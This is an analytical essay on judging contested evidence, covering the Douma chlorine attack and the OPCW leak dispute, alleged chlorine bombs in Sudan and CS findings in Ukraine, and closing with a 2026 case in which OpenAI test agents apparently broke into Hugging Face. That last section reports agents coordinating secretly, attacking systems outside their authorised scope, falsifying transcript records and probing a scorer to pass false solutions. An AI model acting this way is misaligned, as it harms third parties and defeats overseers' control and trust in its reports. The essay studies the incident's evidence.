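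The rest of the evidence favours an air drop. Observers recorded 28 take-offs by Mi-8/17 helicopters on 6 April, when the bombing resumed, and the IIT established that the Tiger Forces had such helicopters at Dumayr. Witnesses in nearby basements heard objects fall without a normal explosion and then smelled chlorine. *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (Arab News, 2023) reports that, according to the IIT, Syrian forces had modified and filled the cylinders at the airbase.

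For the attack to have been staged, rebels would have had to carry two cylinders into separate buildings during a heavy bombardment. The IIT asked Syria and Russia for concrete information supporting their version and received none. Henderson's assessment was a reason to redo the ballistics analysis, but it does not outweigh this evidence.

### Could chlorine kill like this?

Chlorine irritates the eyes and throat at once, so people usually try to get away. The dead in Douma seemed to have collapsed before they could. The number of casualties was one reason American officials suspected sarin, while critics of the FFM took the apparent mismatch with chlorine as a sign of staging.

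The leaked documents included minutes of a June 2018 meeting between FFM staff and toxicologists. The toxicologists thought the rapid, heavy foaming did not fit chlorine, but could not name a chemical that fitted better. The final report kept some of this doubt, describing the foam as thicker than normal airway secretions and stating that many chemicals could explain what the videos showed. But its main text doesn't mention that any expert had specifically doubted chlorine. Readers needed to know this because the same report concluded that chlorine was the likely agent.

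The idea of instant collapse relied partly on where the bodies lay. One video suggests that people had already moved many of them into a single room, so their positions are poor evidence of how quickly they died.

The IIT attributed the deaths to the concentration of the gas. The cylinder on the roof burst and released its contents quickly through the hole into the room below. Two independent computer models showed the gas, which is 2.5 times as heavy as air, flowing down through the building.

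OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told the Security Council that some residents were sheltering from bombs in the basement, where the gas collected. Others, he said, knew that chlorine sinks and went upstairs, towards the cylinder (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*).

This is a good explanation of why so many people died, and it doesn't require sarin. It also fits a video from about an hour after the attack, which shows frost on the cylinder. Liquefied gas cools its container as it escapes, so the frost is strong evidence against a hoax with an empty cylinder. We can't tell from the frost whether the full cylinder fell or somebody placed it. Without autopsies, any conclusion about the cause of death still depends on the gas models and the circumstances.

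### Traces and drafts

Whelan objected mainly to how the interim report had been edited. In a June 2018 email, which WikiLeaks published in November 2019, he protested that a rewritten draft misrepresented the facts. The draft stated that chlorine, or another chemical containing reactive chlorine, had probably come from the cylinders. It also left out the low concentrations of chlorinated compounds that the laboratories had found, in some cases one or two parts per billion.

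The interim report the OPCW published in July was more cautious than that draft. The OPCW listed the chlorinated compounds and said it was still assessing their significance. Whelan's objection to the draft was therefore reasonable and seems to have had some effect. But that doesn't show that the OPCW was wrong to identify chlorine as the likely agent in its final report eight months later.

A tiny amount of a compound can be good evidence if it is missing where no gas went. The main text of the final report refers to the "levels" of these compounds without giving any, so readers could not judge this. The IIT later supplied better comparisons:

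- **Distance from the cylinder:** The more heavily chlorinated compounds appeared near the hole in the roof, and only the lighter ones in the street. A control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount of either.
- **Re-exposure:** A laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine. Trichlorophenol increased five-fold in the most exposed pieces and 100-fold in the least exposed. If this second dose used up all the available material, the original exposure had already converted about 20 percent of it in the first group and 1 percent in the second. The more exposed pieces came from floor level, where a heavy gas would collect.
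- **Tetrachlorophenol:** The IIT's chemist explained that chlorine gas produces this compound at high concentrations, while nobody has documented bleach doing so. It can also come from a wood preservative, but that leaves another compound behind, which the laboratories did not find.

Faking this pattern with bleach would have required treating each surface at a different strength and guessing where inspectors would take samples. Scientists did not know at the time that bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol together were a sign of chlorine in conifer wood. These facts and the frost make a bleach hoax very unlikely.

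The evidence has two weak points. At the apartment building, the only tetrachlorophenol was found in concrete that a third party had collected on 8 April, although the IIT reconstructed the sample's chain of custody. At the second building, inspectors collected the samples themselves, but nobody died there.

The FFM had also found tetrachlorophenol in dust from the hospital tunnel, together with pesticides. The IIT's chapter on chemical analysis does not discuss that sample. Gas could have drifted into the tunnel, because its entrance is about 50 metres from the apartment building and witnesses saw a yellow-green cloud nearby. But the compound could also have come from another source in the area, and more control samples would have helped settle this.

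### The inquiry into the leaks

In February 2020, the OPCW published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The investigators found that both men had breached confidentiality. They described Henderson as a minor contributor who was not a member of the FFM and did not have all the evidence, and noted that Whelan had left the OPCW before most of the analysis. Arias said the two men were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

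These facts are a reason to give the inspectors' conclusions less weight than the final report's. They don't show whether Henderson's calculations were wrong. Whelan's departure is also not a reason to dismiss his complaint about the interim draft, since he made it while still at the OPCW.

Arias had earlier said that Henderson's paper was also left out because it pointed towards a perpetrator, and identifying one was outside the FFM's mandate. This reason is only partly convincing. A finding that rebels placed the cylinders would implicate them, but the FFM had itself published an analysis of whether the cylinders had come through the roofs. It could have included the opposing argument without naming anyone.

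The OPCW was willing to answer criticism in public when it came from a government. Its *Response of the Technical Secretariat to Note Verbale No. 9* (May 2019) reproduced Syria's technical comments word for word and replied to them. The OPCW could have treated its own inspectors' objections the same way. The International Court of Justice, for example, published Judge Zoričić's dissent in the *Corfu Channel* case, which let readers weigh it against the majority's reasoning.

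An annex setting out the ballistic and toxicological objections, with a reply to each, would have done less harm than withholding them. Russia and Syria used the leaked papers anyway, and the full technical answer did not appear until January 2023. The main argument against publishing dissent is that an accused government will quote it and ignore the reply. Inspectors might also become more cautious in internal debates if they expected their words to appear in the press.

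Publishing methods also helps outsiders catch small errors. The FFM cited a public weather website for a southeasterly wind on the evening of the attack, while the IIT used data from the World Meteorological Organization and found a southwesterly one. The difference matters little here, but anyone can see it and judge its effect on the gas models.

Some of the evidence has to stay secret. The IIT identified four suspected perpetrators in one air force unit but did not publish their names, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack* (Lincoln Daily News). Witnesses with relatives in Syria also needed protection. Neither concern justified withholding a calculation about a steel cylinder and a concrete roof.

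## Sudan, 2024–2026: an accusation still without samples

Inspectors reached Douma late, but none have reached any of the places in Sudan where the army allegedly used chemical weapons. The allegations go back a decade.

In September 2016 Amnesty International published *Scorched Earth, Poisoned Air*, about a government offensive in Jebel Marra, a mountainous part of Darfur in western Sudan. Its researchers could not enter the area, so they interviewed survivors remotely and collected photographs of blistered and discoloured skin. They counted at least 30 likely chemical attacks that year and estimated that 200 to 250 people had died. Survivors described smoke from bombs and rockets, which suggested that the government was responsible. Two outside experts suspected a blister agent such as sulfur mustard but could not confirm one from pictures and symptoms.

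The OPCW replied that it could not draw any conclusion from the report without more information and evidence. Sudan denied the charge, and no member state demanded an inspection. That was a missed opportunity, because mustard, unlike chlorine, can persist in soil for months.

Since April 2023, the Sudanese Armed Forces, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, have been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group formerly allied with them.

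### A determination with nothing attached

The United States sanctioned Burhan on 16 January 2025, partly over chemical weapons, but published no evidence, as Kimball notes in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (2026). On 24 April, the State Department formally determined that Sudan's government had used such weapons in 2024. It announced the determination on 22 May, and sanctions took effect on 27 June, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

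The US government made the determination under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991. Once it has persuasive information of a "substantial possibility" that another government used such weapons, it has 60 days to decide whether that happened. Officials must weigh physical and circumstantial evidence, the accounts of victims and witnesses, and how easily the accused could get the weapon. They must also consider whether the accused would admit a UN fact-finding team, whereas the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to take a refusal of access into account.

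The Act does not set a standard of proof for the decision. It requires a report to Congress, but officials don't have to publish their evidence, and in this case they at first gave no place or date for the attacks. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered to the OPCW in November 2025, said that the finding followed "rigorous analysis". It mentioned chlorine only as something the media had "also alleged", which left open which chemical the US finding concerned.

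The determination therefore covers both use and perpetrator, but outsiders cannot check either finding. They can trust it only as far as they trust American intelligence, whose record includes the weapons claims about the Khartoum factory in 1998 and Iraq in 2003.

### A serial number on a cylinder

The first evidence that outsiders could check came from the broadcaster France 24 on 9 October 2025. (Some later articles say November, probably because one version is dated 29 November.) France 24's *The first proof of the use of chemical weapons* (2025) covers two incidents north of Khartoum. One large yellow cylinder fell on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024, and another fell on the al-Jaili oil refinery, five kilometres away, on 13 September. The RSF held both places, and the army was trying to retake the refinery.

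The journalists used satellite images to work out where people had filmed the cylinders. Human Rights Watch checked the locations independently, according to its *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*. Five experts told France 24 that the images were consistent with an air drop.

The cylinder at Garri had a legible serial number, GC-1983-1715, and the journalists traced it through shipping records:

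- **14 July 2024:** A ship left a port near Mumbai with this cylinder and 16 others, listed as liquid chlorine.
- **9 August:** The cylinders reached Port Sudan, the provisional capital of the army-led government.
- **17 August:** The importer, Ports Engineering Company, collected them.
- **5 September:** An account supporting the RSF posted a video of the cylinder at Garri.

An army colonel runs Ports Engineering. C4ADS, an American non-profit that tracks illicit trade and worked with France 24, found that a sanctioned conglomerate tied to the army owns most of the company. The Indian exporter said the importer had promised to use the chlorine only for a drinking-water system at Tawila, in White Nile State. But UNICEF, which launched that project, told France 24 that it had never worked with Ports Engineering and that the system uses chlorine powder.

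The serial number is the best public evidence in the case, and it bears mainly on who was responsible. In Syria, a chlorine cylinder alone didn't show who had used it, but this one had gone to an army-linked company 19 days before it appeared at an enemy base. If the RSF staged the scene, it had to get the cylinder within those 19 days and damage it convincingly. That is possible, since armies lose supplies to each other, but an air drop by the army is a much simpler explanation.

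The RSF has used drones but has not shown that it has combat aircraft, according to Arab News' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025). A full cylinder of this type holds about a tonne of chlorine, which is too heavy for most drones.

The evidence about the agent is weaker. The shipping papers show what the cylinder held when it left India, and a video shows a yellow-green cloud over the base. But geolocation can establish only where the video was filmed, not when, and according to Human Rights Watch's caption, a pro-RSF account posted it in May 2025, eight months after the attack and in the same month as the American announcement.

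The RSF could have helped settle the matter by collecting samples. ADF's *Evidence supports claim that Sudan army used chlorine gas against RSF* (2025) reports that RSF fighters took pictures inside the Garri base. The army did not retake the refinery until January 2025, so the RSF had about four months to collect soil or a piece of the cylinder there. It doesn't seem to have sent any samples to an outside laboratory. A sample from a warring party would have had a doubtful chain of custody, but a laboratory could still have tested it for the compounds that helped investigators at Douma.

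France 24 could not determine whether the importer wanted the chlorine to make weapons or to treat water, because neither the company nor the army answered its questions. In a video on Dailymotion, its journalists said they had no indication that anyone died or suffered long-term injuries. At least 123 more cylinders had reached Sudan through the same importer, and France 24 could not trace them.

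### The dossier

On 5 September 2026, The Washington Post and The New York Times each published an investigation based on files from Middle Eastern security officials. Infobae's *Documentos revelan un presunto arsenal de armas químicas en Sudán* (2026) carried the Post's account in Spanish, and Khaleej Times' *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026) reprinted the New York Times account. The New York Times received nearly 150 documents, images, videos and voice notes, along with several thousand text messages. Much of this material apparently came from the phones of senior Sudanese officers.

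The files describe a secret army unit that made chlorine bombs during 2024. Welders fitted barbecue-style gas tanks with nose cones, fins and spring-loaded strikers. The head of the project, whom the Times names as Brigadier General Tariq Hussain, reported a successful test drop in July. By October he reported nearly 300 bombs, most of them at the airport in Merowe. Another exchange from late 2024 appears to show that the army had used 106.

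Some of the details can be checked against one another. Hussain described a bomb with about 33 pounds (15 kg) of chlorine, and wrote that 20 cylinders from Egypt would fill 1,100 such bombs. That is about 820 kg per cylinder, which is plausible because the cylinders hold roughly a tonne and the messages also mention leaks. This consistency makes careless invention less likely, though a careful forger could also have got the figures right.

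Digital forensics experts found no sign of manipulation in the audio and the main images that the Post showed them. That finding does not authenticate the text messages, which reached the newspaper as documents listing phone numbers and, in some cases, supposed names. The texts contain some of the most serious claims, including the one about the 106 bombs. The Post called a number linked to Tariq Madani, apparently its name for the same man. The person who answered said his name was Tariq but that he was a civilian and knew nothing about chemical weapons.

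Nobody outside the newspapers knows which government supplied the files. According to the Post, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are key supporters of the army, while Western officials and human rights groups say the United Arab Emirates backs the RSF. A government that backs one side could still have supplied genuine files, but it might have held back those that didn't help its case.

The files also differ from France 24's findings about the weapon. France 24 documented large industrial cylinders, whereas Hussain's unit built much smaller bombs, and the Times could not explain the difference. A forger trying to match the public videos would probably have put the same weapon in the dossier. But the difference also means that the two sources do not confirm each other's account of the munition.

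There should also have been more reports if 106 chemical bombs were used. Hussain claimed that a strike on a munitions factory on 17 October 2024 caused heavy casualties, but the Times found no mention of it in RSF statements or on social media at the time. He may have exaggerated to impress his superiors. Troops under bombardment might also not have noticed the gas, particularly when explosives went off with it, because the amounts would have been small. At 15 kg each, 106 bombs would have held about 1.6 tonnes of chlorine, less than the two big cylinders combined.

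The dossier is better evidence of a weapons programme than of attacks. The Convention bans making and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, so evidence of production would be enough to prove a violation. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that adapting gas canisters to spread a toxic gas would be a breach "straight away". Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought the material was consistent with a chemical weapons programme but not enough to show that anyone had used the bombs. But RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) quotes Williams as saying that the stockpile "cannot be definitively verified from visual evidence alone".

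The files contain evidence about the top of the chain of command, which investigators in Syria mostly lacked. In intercepted messages from shortly after the American announcement in May 2025, Burhan tells Hussain to "remove all traces" of the project. Hussain replies that this was done a month earlier. If genuine, the exchange is strong evidence that Burhan knew about the programme and wanted to hide it, but it doesn't show that he ordered any particular attack.

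### Eight witnesses in Nairobi

Four days after the newspaper articles, Euronews' *Investigation finds evidence of possible chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) revealed a third inquiry. A team of former OPCW officials had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and written a 32-page report. The witnesses included a health worker, people who had helped in emergencies and others present at the incidents.

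Two of them, interviewed separately, described seeing a military aircraft and barrel-like objects during the attack on the refinery, followed by strange emissions and smells. About 20 workers developed breathing problems and went to the refinery's clinic. Photographs from the time show men in oxygen masks at the plant, which is consistent with this account.

The team treated these accounts more cautiously than American officials had treated those of the Hmong. They found credible and consistent evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but not enough to conclude that a chemical weapon was the cause. The symptoms fitted an airborne irritant, but the team could not identify it and had not established who operated the aircraft. They suggested looking for the clinic's records, which could show when the symptoms began and what injuries the workers had.

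That caution was sensible, particularly at a refinery, where a bomb could release irritants without containing any itself. Two witnesses interviewed separately are also only partly independent if both had seen the same footage, and videos of the barrels had been online since September 2024.

Mark Albon, who used to head the JIM's investigation unit, went further at a press event later in September. According to The National, he said there was "a very strong circumstantial case" for a chemical weapon at al-Jaili. But he also said that the passage of time and the lack of access made it impossible to identify the chemical, and al-Jaili was the only incident for which he thought the evidence was strong.

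| Source | Did anyone use a chemical weapon? | Which agent? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US determination | Yes, in 2024 | Not named in the 2025 statement | Sudanese government |
| France 24 | Yes, twice | Chlorine | The army, as the only force able to make the drops |
| Newspaper dossier | Officers' messages claim so | Chlorine | A named army unit, with Burhan's knowledge |
| Former OPCW officials | Not established, though exposure is credible | An unidentified irritant | Not established |

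These are fewer than four independent sources. Three people told the Times that American officials used some of the dossier's images in January 2025 to assess whether Sudan had chemical weapons. The April 2025 determination may therefore rest partly on the same files, and the two newspapers may have had much the same material. France 24's shipping records and the witnesses in Nairobi are more clearly independent.

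For Garri and al-Jaili, the public evidence probably gives reasonable grounds to believe that the army dropped chlorine. This conclusion rests mainly on the cylinder's serial number, and the evidence linking the cylinder to the army is much stronger than the evidence of what it released. The evidence for other attacks does not yet meet the same standard.

### Sudan's answer

Sudan denies having used or developed chemical weapons. On 29 May 2025, its foreign ministry announced a national committee to investigate the allegations, and said in the same press release that it did not believe them. Six days later, in a formal note to the OPCW, *مذكرة شفهية* (2025), Mauritania asked how, given that statement, the committee would remain impartial and whether it would use independent investigators.

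The committee presented an interim report at the OPCW in July 2026. It had found no "material, technical, or documentary evidence" for the allegations in the places it examined, as Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. According to SpaceWar, Sudan's health ministry had already announced that tests and medical records since April 2025 showed no chemical or radioactive contamination in Khartoum state.

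These results are weak evidence for or against chlorine use, and the radiation readings are irrelevant to it. The ministry began its tests seven months after the September attacks, so it would probably have found nothing whether or not the army had dropped chlorine.

Records would be more useful than soil samples. The committee could trace what happened to cylinder GC-1983-1715 after 17 August 2024, account for the other imports and release the refinery clinic's files with the patients' names removed. The government should be able to obtain most of this evidence, if it survives. An explanation backed by delivery records could seriously weaken the case against the army, so failing to provide one should count for more than a general denial.

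The committee's independence is also in doubt. According to a letter in the dossier, the committee's advisers included Hussain, the alleged head of the bomb project. If the letter is genuine, a suspect was helping to investigate himself. But the army calls the dossier baseless, and the letter can't prove that the rest of the files are authentic.

In July 2026 Nicole Shampaine, the American ambassador to the OPCW, said of the inquiry that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute for treaty compliance and independent verification", and asked Sudan to give the OPCW unhindered access. New American sanctions took effect on 20 July. Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to check the claims on the ground, and that Washington had never responded.

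The invitation deserves some credit, because a government with something to hide takes a risk when it admits its accuser, though the risk is smaller if it has had time to clean up and can choose what the visitors see. Few countries would treat a verdict from American experts as impartial, whichever way it went. Sudan could instead invite the OPCW, which told The National it was ready to offer further support if formally asked. The United States could have accepted on condition that OPCW inspectors came too. Because the United States has not replied, Sudan can claim, with some justification, that it offered access and was ignored.

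### Deadlock in The Hague

In its note, Mauritania had asked the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain clarification from Sudan under Article IX of the Convention. Besides its questions about the committee, it asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the war and whether Sudan possessed any. The treaty sets a ten-day deadline for an answer, but the process was still open almost 18 months later. The head of Sudan's committee nevertheless maintained that the government had answered every question precisely.

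The Council has an intermediate option that needs no access to Sudan. If a member finds a clarification inadequate, the Council can ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information. Such a group could study the serial number, the shipping papers and the original video files, but the material that governments gave it would limit what it could establish.

Any member state could also demand a challenge inspection, as Human Rights Watch urged in October 2025, but none is known to have done so. The usual fear that an inspection will find nothing is especially reasonable here, because the army now controls Khartoum and the refinery, and the dossier suggests that the unit removed its equipment in spring 2025. An inspection of Merowe might still find bomb parts or filling equipment. If inspectors found an empty hangar, Sudan would claim to have been cleared,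 even though the result would be consistent with either innocence or a successful clean-up.

OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told member states on 24 November 2026 that she had offered Sudan technical help with its inquiry and was waiting for the results. She found it disappointing that "so far, no detailed information has been shared with the secretariat", The National reported. She urged states with relevant evidence to submit it, confidentially if necessary.

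Her sentence doesn't specify who had failed to share the information, and each side took her to mean the other. SUNA (2026), Sudan's state news agency, wrote that no state had sent evidence for the accusations and concluded that they lacked support. Sky News Arabia's *طرد سلطة بورتسودان من مجلس "حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية"* reported that the Director-General was disappointed with the Sudanese authorities for providing no details.

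Her next sentence at least partly supports SUNA's reading, because an appeal to states that hold evidence is mainly an appeal to the accusers. But SUNA's conclusion does not follow, because a government, a newspaper or an intelligence agency can have evidence that the Secretariat lacks. Sky News Arabia's version is also partly fair, since Dallafior was still waiting for Sudan's findings.

Either government could break the deadlock on its own. The United States could give the OPCW its evidence in confidence. It may need permission from the agency that supplied some of the files, but two newspapers have now described those files in detail, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding them than it was in 2025. Sudan could hand over the import and hospital records.

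Other governments disagreed about how much had been established. Britain told the conference that chemical weapons use would be a grave threat "if substantiated", according to allAfrica, and asked Sudan to complete a credible investigation. Romania treated the development and use of chemical weapons in Sudan as fact and condemned both.

On the same day, the conference approved a new group of African members for the Executive Council that did not include Sudan. Sudan will keep its seat until its term ends in May 2027, although Sky News Arabia called the change an expulsion. Rwanda lost its place in the same rotation. The change is not a finding about chlorine, though it may reflect diplomatic pressure, since Washington had threatened in March to reconsider Sudan's seat.

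### Ukraine, where the victim could collect samples

In May 2024, a year before the Sudan determination, the United States announced under the same 1991 law that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. It also accused Russia of using riot control agents in combat, which the Convention forbids, although it allows police to use them. As with Sudan, the United States published no supporting evidence, and Russia denied the charge. The OPCW said that month that the information it had from Russia and Ukraine was "insufficiently substantiated".

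Ukraine could supply samples because its soldiers held the trenches where the grenades landed, and as a member state it could ask the OPCW for help. Ukrainian officials gave the organisation a grenade shell and soil from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region, with records showing who had handled them. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in the shell and the soil. Two more reports in the first half of 2025 also confirmed CS.

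None of those three reports confirmed chloropicrin or named the side that had used the grenades. In September 2026, allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* still described chloropicrin as a substance that Russia is accused of using. The tests therefore support the charge about riot control agents but don't confirm the more serious one, about chloropicrin. They don't refute it either, because the Ukrainian samples came from a handful of incidents and the American claim may concern others.

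In Sudan only the accused government could ask the OPCW for this kind of help.

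## The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026: the developer's own logs as evidence

Sudan's government has withheld the records that could test the charge against it. OpenAI likewise held most of the evidence about the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, but it admitted responsibility and let outsiders read many of its records.

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attackers were AI agents, copies of a model that carry out a task on their own by running commands and reading the results. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit flaws in software, and they went far beyond the test. The main dates were these:

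- **8 July:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, until the company cut off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It announced this the next day.
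- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a separate report written with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

### What each company could see

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and blamed the intrusion on an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know which model powered it. The blogger Dubach adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

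| Question | Hugging Face's records | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attacker an AI system? | Yes | Confirmed |
| Whose was it? | Traces of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account | OpenAI's |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What was it doing? | Breaking into servers and copying data | Taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill |
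| How many agents took part? | Unknown | About 700 |
| On whose instructions? | Unknown | Test instructions that did not allow the attack, then requests from other agents |

OpenAI did not realise from Hugging Face's announcement that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI's technical report says that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved to a separate storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

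The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of them in public, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name pointed to OpenAI, but it could not show whether the intruder was a model, an employee or an outsider who had broken into OpenAI. A match on the credentials, the server and the storage account together is much harder to explain as coincidence than a match on any one of them.

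OpenAI's records of its agents' actions supplied the rest of the evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the date Hugging Face gives for shutting them out. This is corroboration in the strict sense because different companies kept the two sets of records.

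OpenAI's admission is also good evidence, since a company has little to gain by falsely blaming itself for a break-in. But an admission covers only what the company chooses to admit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of the announcement that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His view was reasonable, but he could not have confirmed it from Hugging Face's logs.

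Neither report identifies anyone who ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their test instructions were to use one specified flaw in a target program, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Once on the message board, agents took assignments from one another, and one agent sent out hundreds. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they complied. The investigators had no mandate to check this.

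### The terms of the outside investigation

Soon after OpenAI's admission, METR publicly called for independent investigations of why AI agents misbehave, according to The Decoder. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of one. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher carried it out, and they depended on OpenAI's consent much as the OPCW's inspectors depended on Syria's.

| Term | What applied |
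|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Excluded | Safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, how training produced the behaviour, OpenAI's own investigation |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

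OpenAI also chose which logs the investigators saw, and at first this was a serious weakness. The investigators received about 80 agent transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, on their first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked among the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

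A report based on that set could have been badly wrong even if no one had lied. The investigators wrote this limitation into their draft, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit. There it provided 1,196 more transcripts, which it had found with a simple text search for the message board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages and found the probable author of 99. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. A sample of 100 doesn't quite support that claim, because 99 successes are also compatible with a true figure of about 95 percent. The coverage is still far better than the OPCW had at Douma.

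The test has one gap. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so if it had removed an agent's transcript and all of that agent's messages, the sample would not have revealed this. But other agents' replies to the missing messages would probably have exposed the removal, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. I think large-scale deliberate concealment is unlikely, but that conclusion relies partly on OpenAI's word.

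OpenAI's control over publication matters more. The company let the investigators print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and gave feedback on the report's emphasis and tone.

The investigators usefully stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it describes a real conflict of interest, because METR needs developers' goodwill to get access next time.

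### How firm are the numbers?

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The first two figures come fairly directly from the records. The figure of 700 depends on how participation is defined. It includes any agent that did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for credentials, so some may have taken part only briefly. An AI model made the classification, and people could check only a little of it.

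The investigators had little choice but to use AI analysts, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered some of the attacking agents. They found that the analysts made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to say plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators noticed no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

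The transcripts also had a chain-of-custody problem, because some agents had altered them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false records of what a command had done. The agents were practising ways to fool the program that would score their test. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

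The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages fairly easily. The investigators found several attempts to change messages but none that succeeded, and they had no transcripts from 19 July. Hugging Face's own logs are therefore especially valuable because they are a record of the attack kept outside OpenAI.

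### Answers or the scoring system?

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents wanted to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym. By August the investigators had concluded instead that the attack seemed to be "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". "Motivated" here refers to the goal that best explains what the agents did, without implying that they have feelings.

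Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed a scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They therefore looked for a way to make a false solution pass.

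They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records, because it depends on how OpenAI set up the test.

The best evidence for the investigators' view is that the agents attacked Hugging Face more than a day after they had learned to produce the flags. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had no reason to keep breaking in after getting them. This inference relies on the agents' behaviour, so it doesn't require trusting what they wrote about their reasons.

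But the agents might have been looking for a worked solution that used the permitted flaw, which would explain equally well why they carried on. The investigators reply that many agents were already confident no such solution existed for their tasks.

To measure the motives, the investigators had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could list several motives for each agent:

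| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common motives. Asked to choose one main motive, the analyst picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. The investigators said that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully.

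The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack. The agent that first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials did so to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. An agent that later led the attack wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs "for exact task". Both could have been looking for solutions or for clues about scoring.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that interest in the scorer was widespread, but only moderately supports the claim that it mattered more than finding solutions. Hugging Face could help test the second claim, because its logs should show which files the agents opened first and which they ignored.

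### What a reasoning trace can prove

Most of the evidence on motive comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do. These traces are often explicit. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

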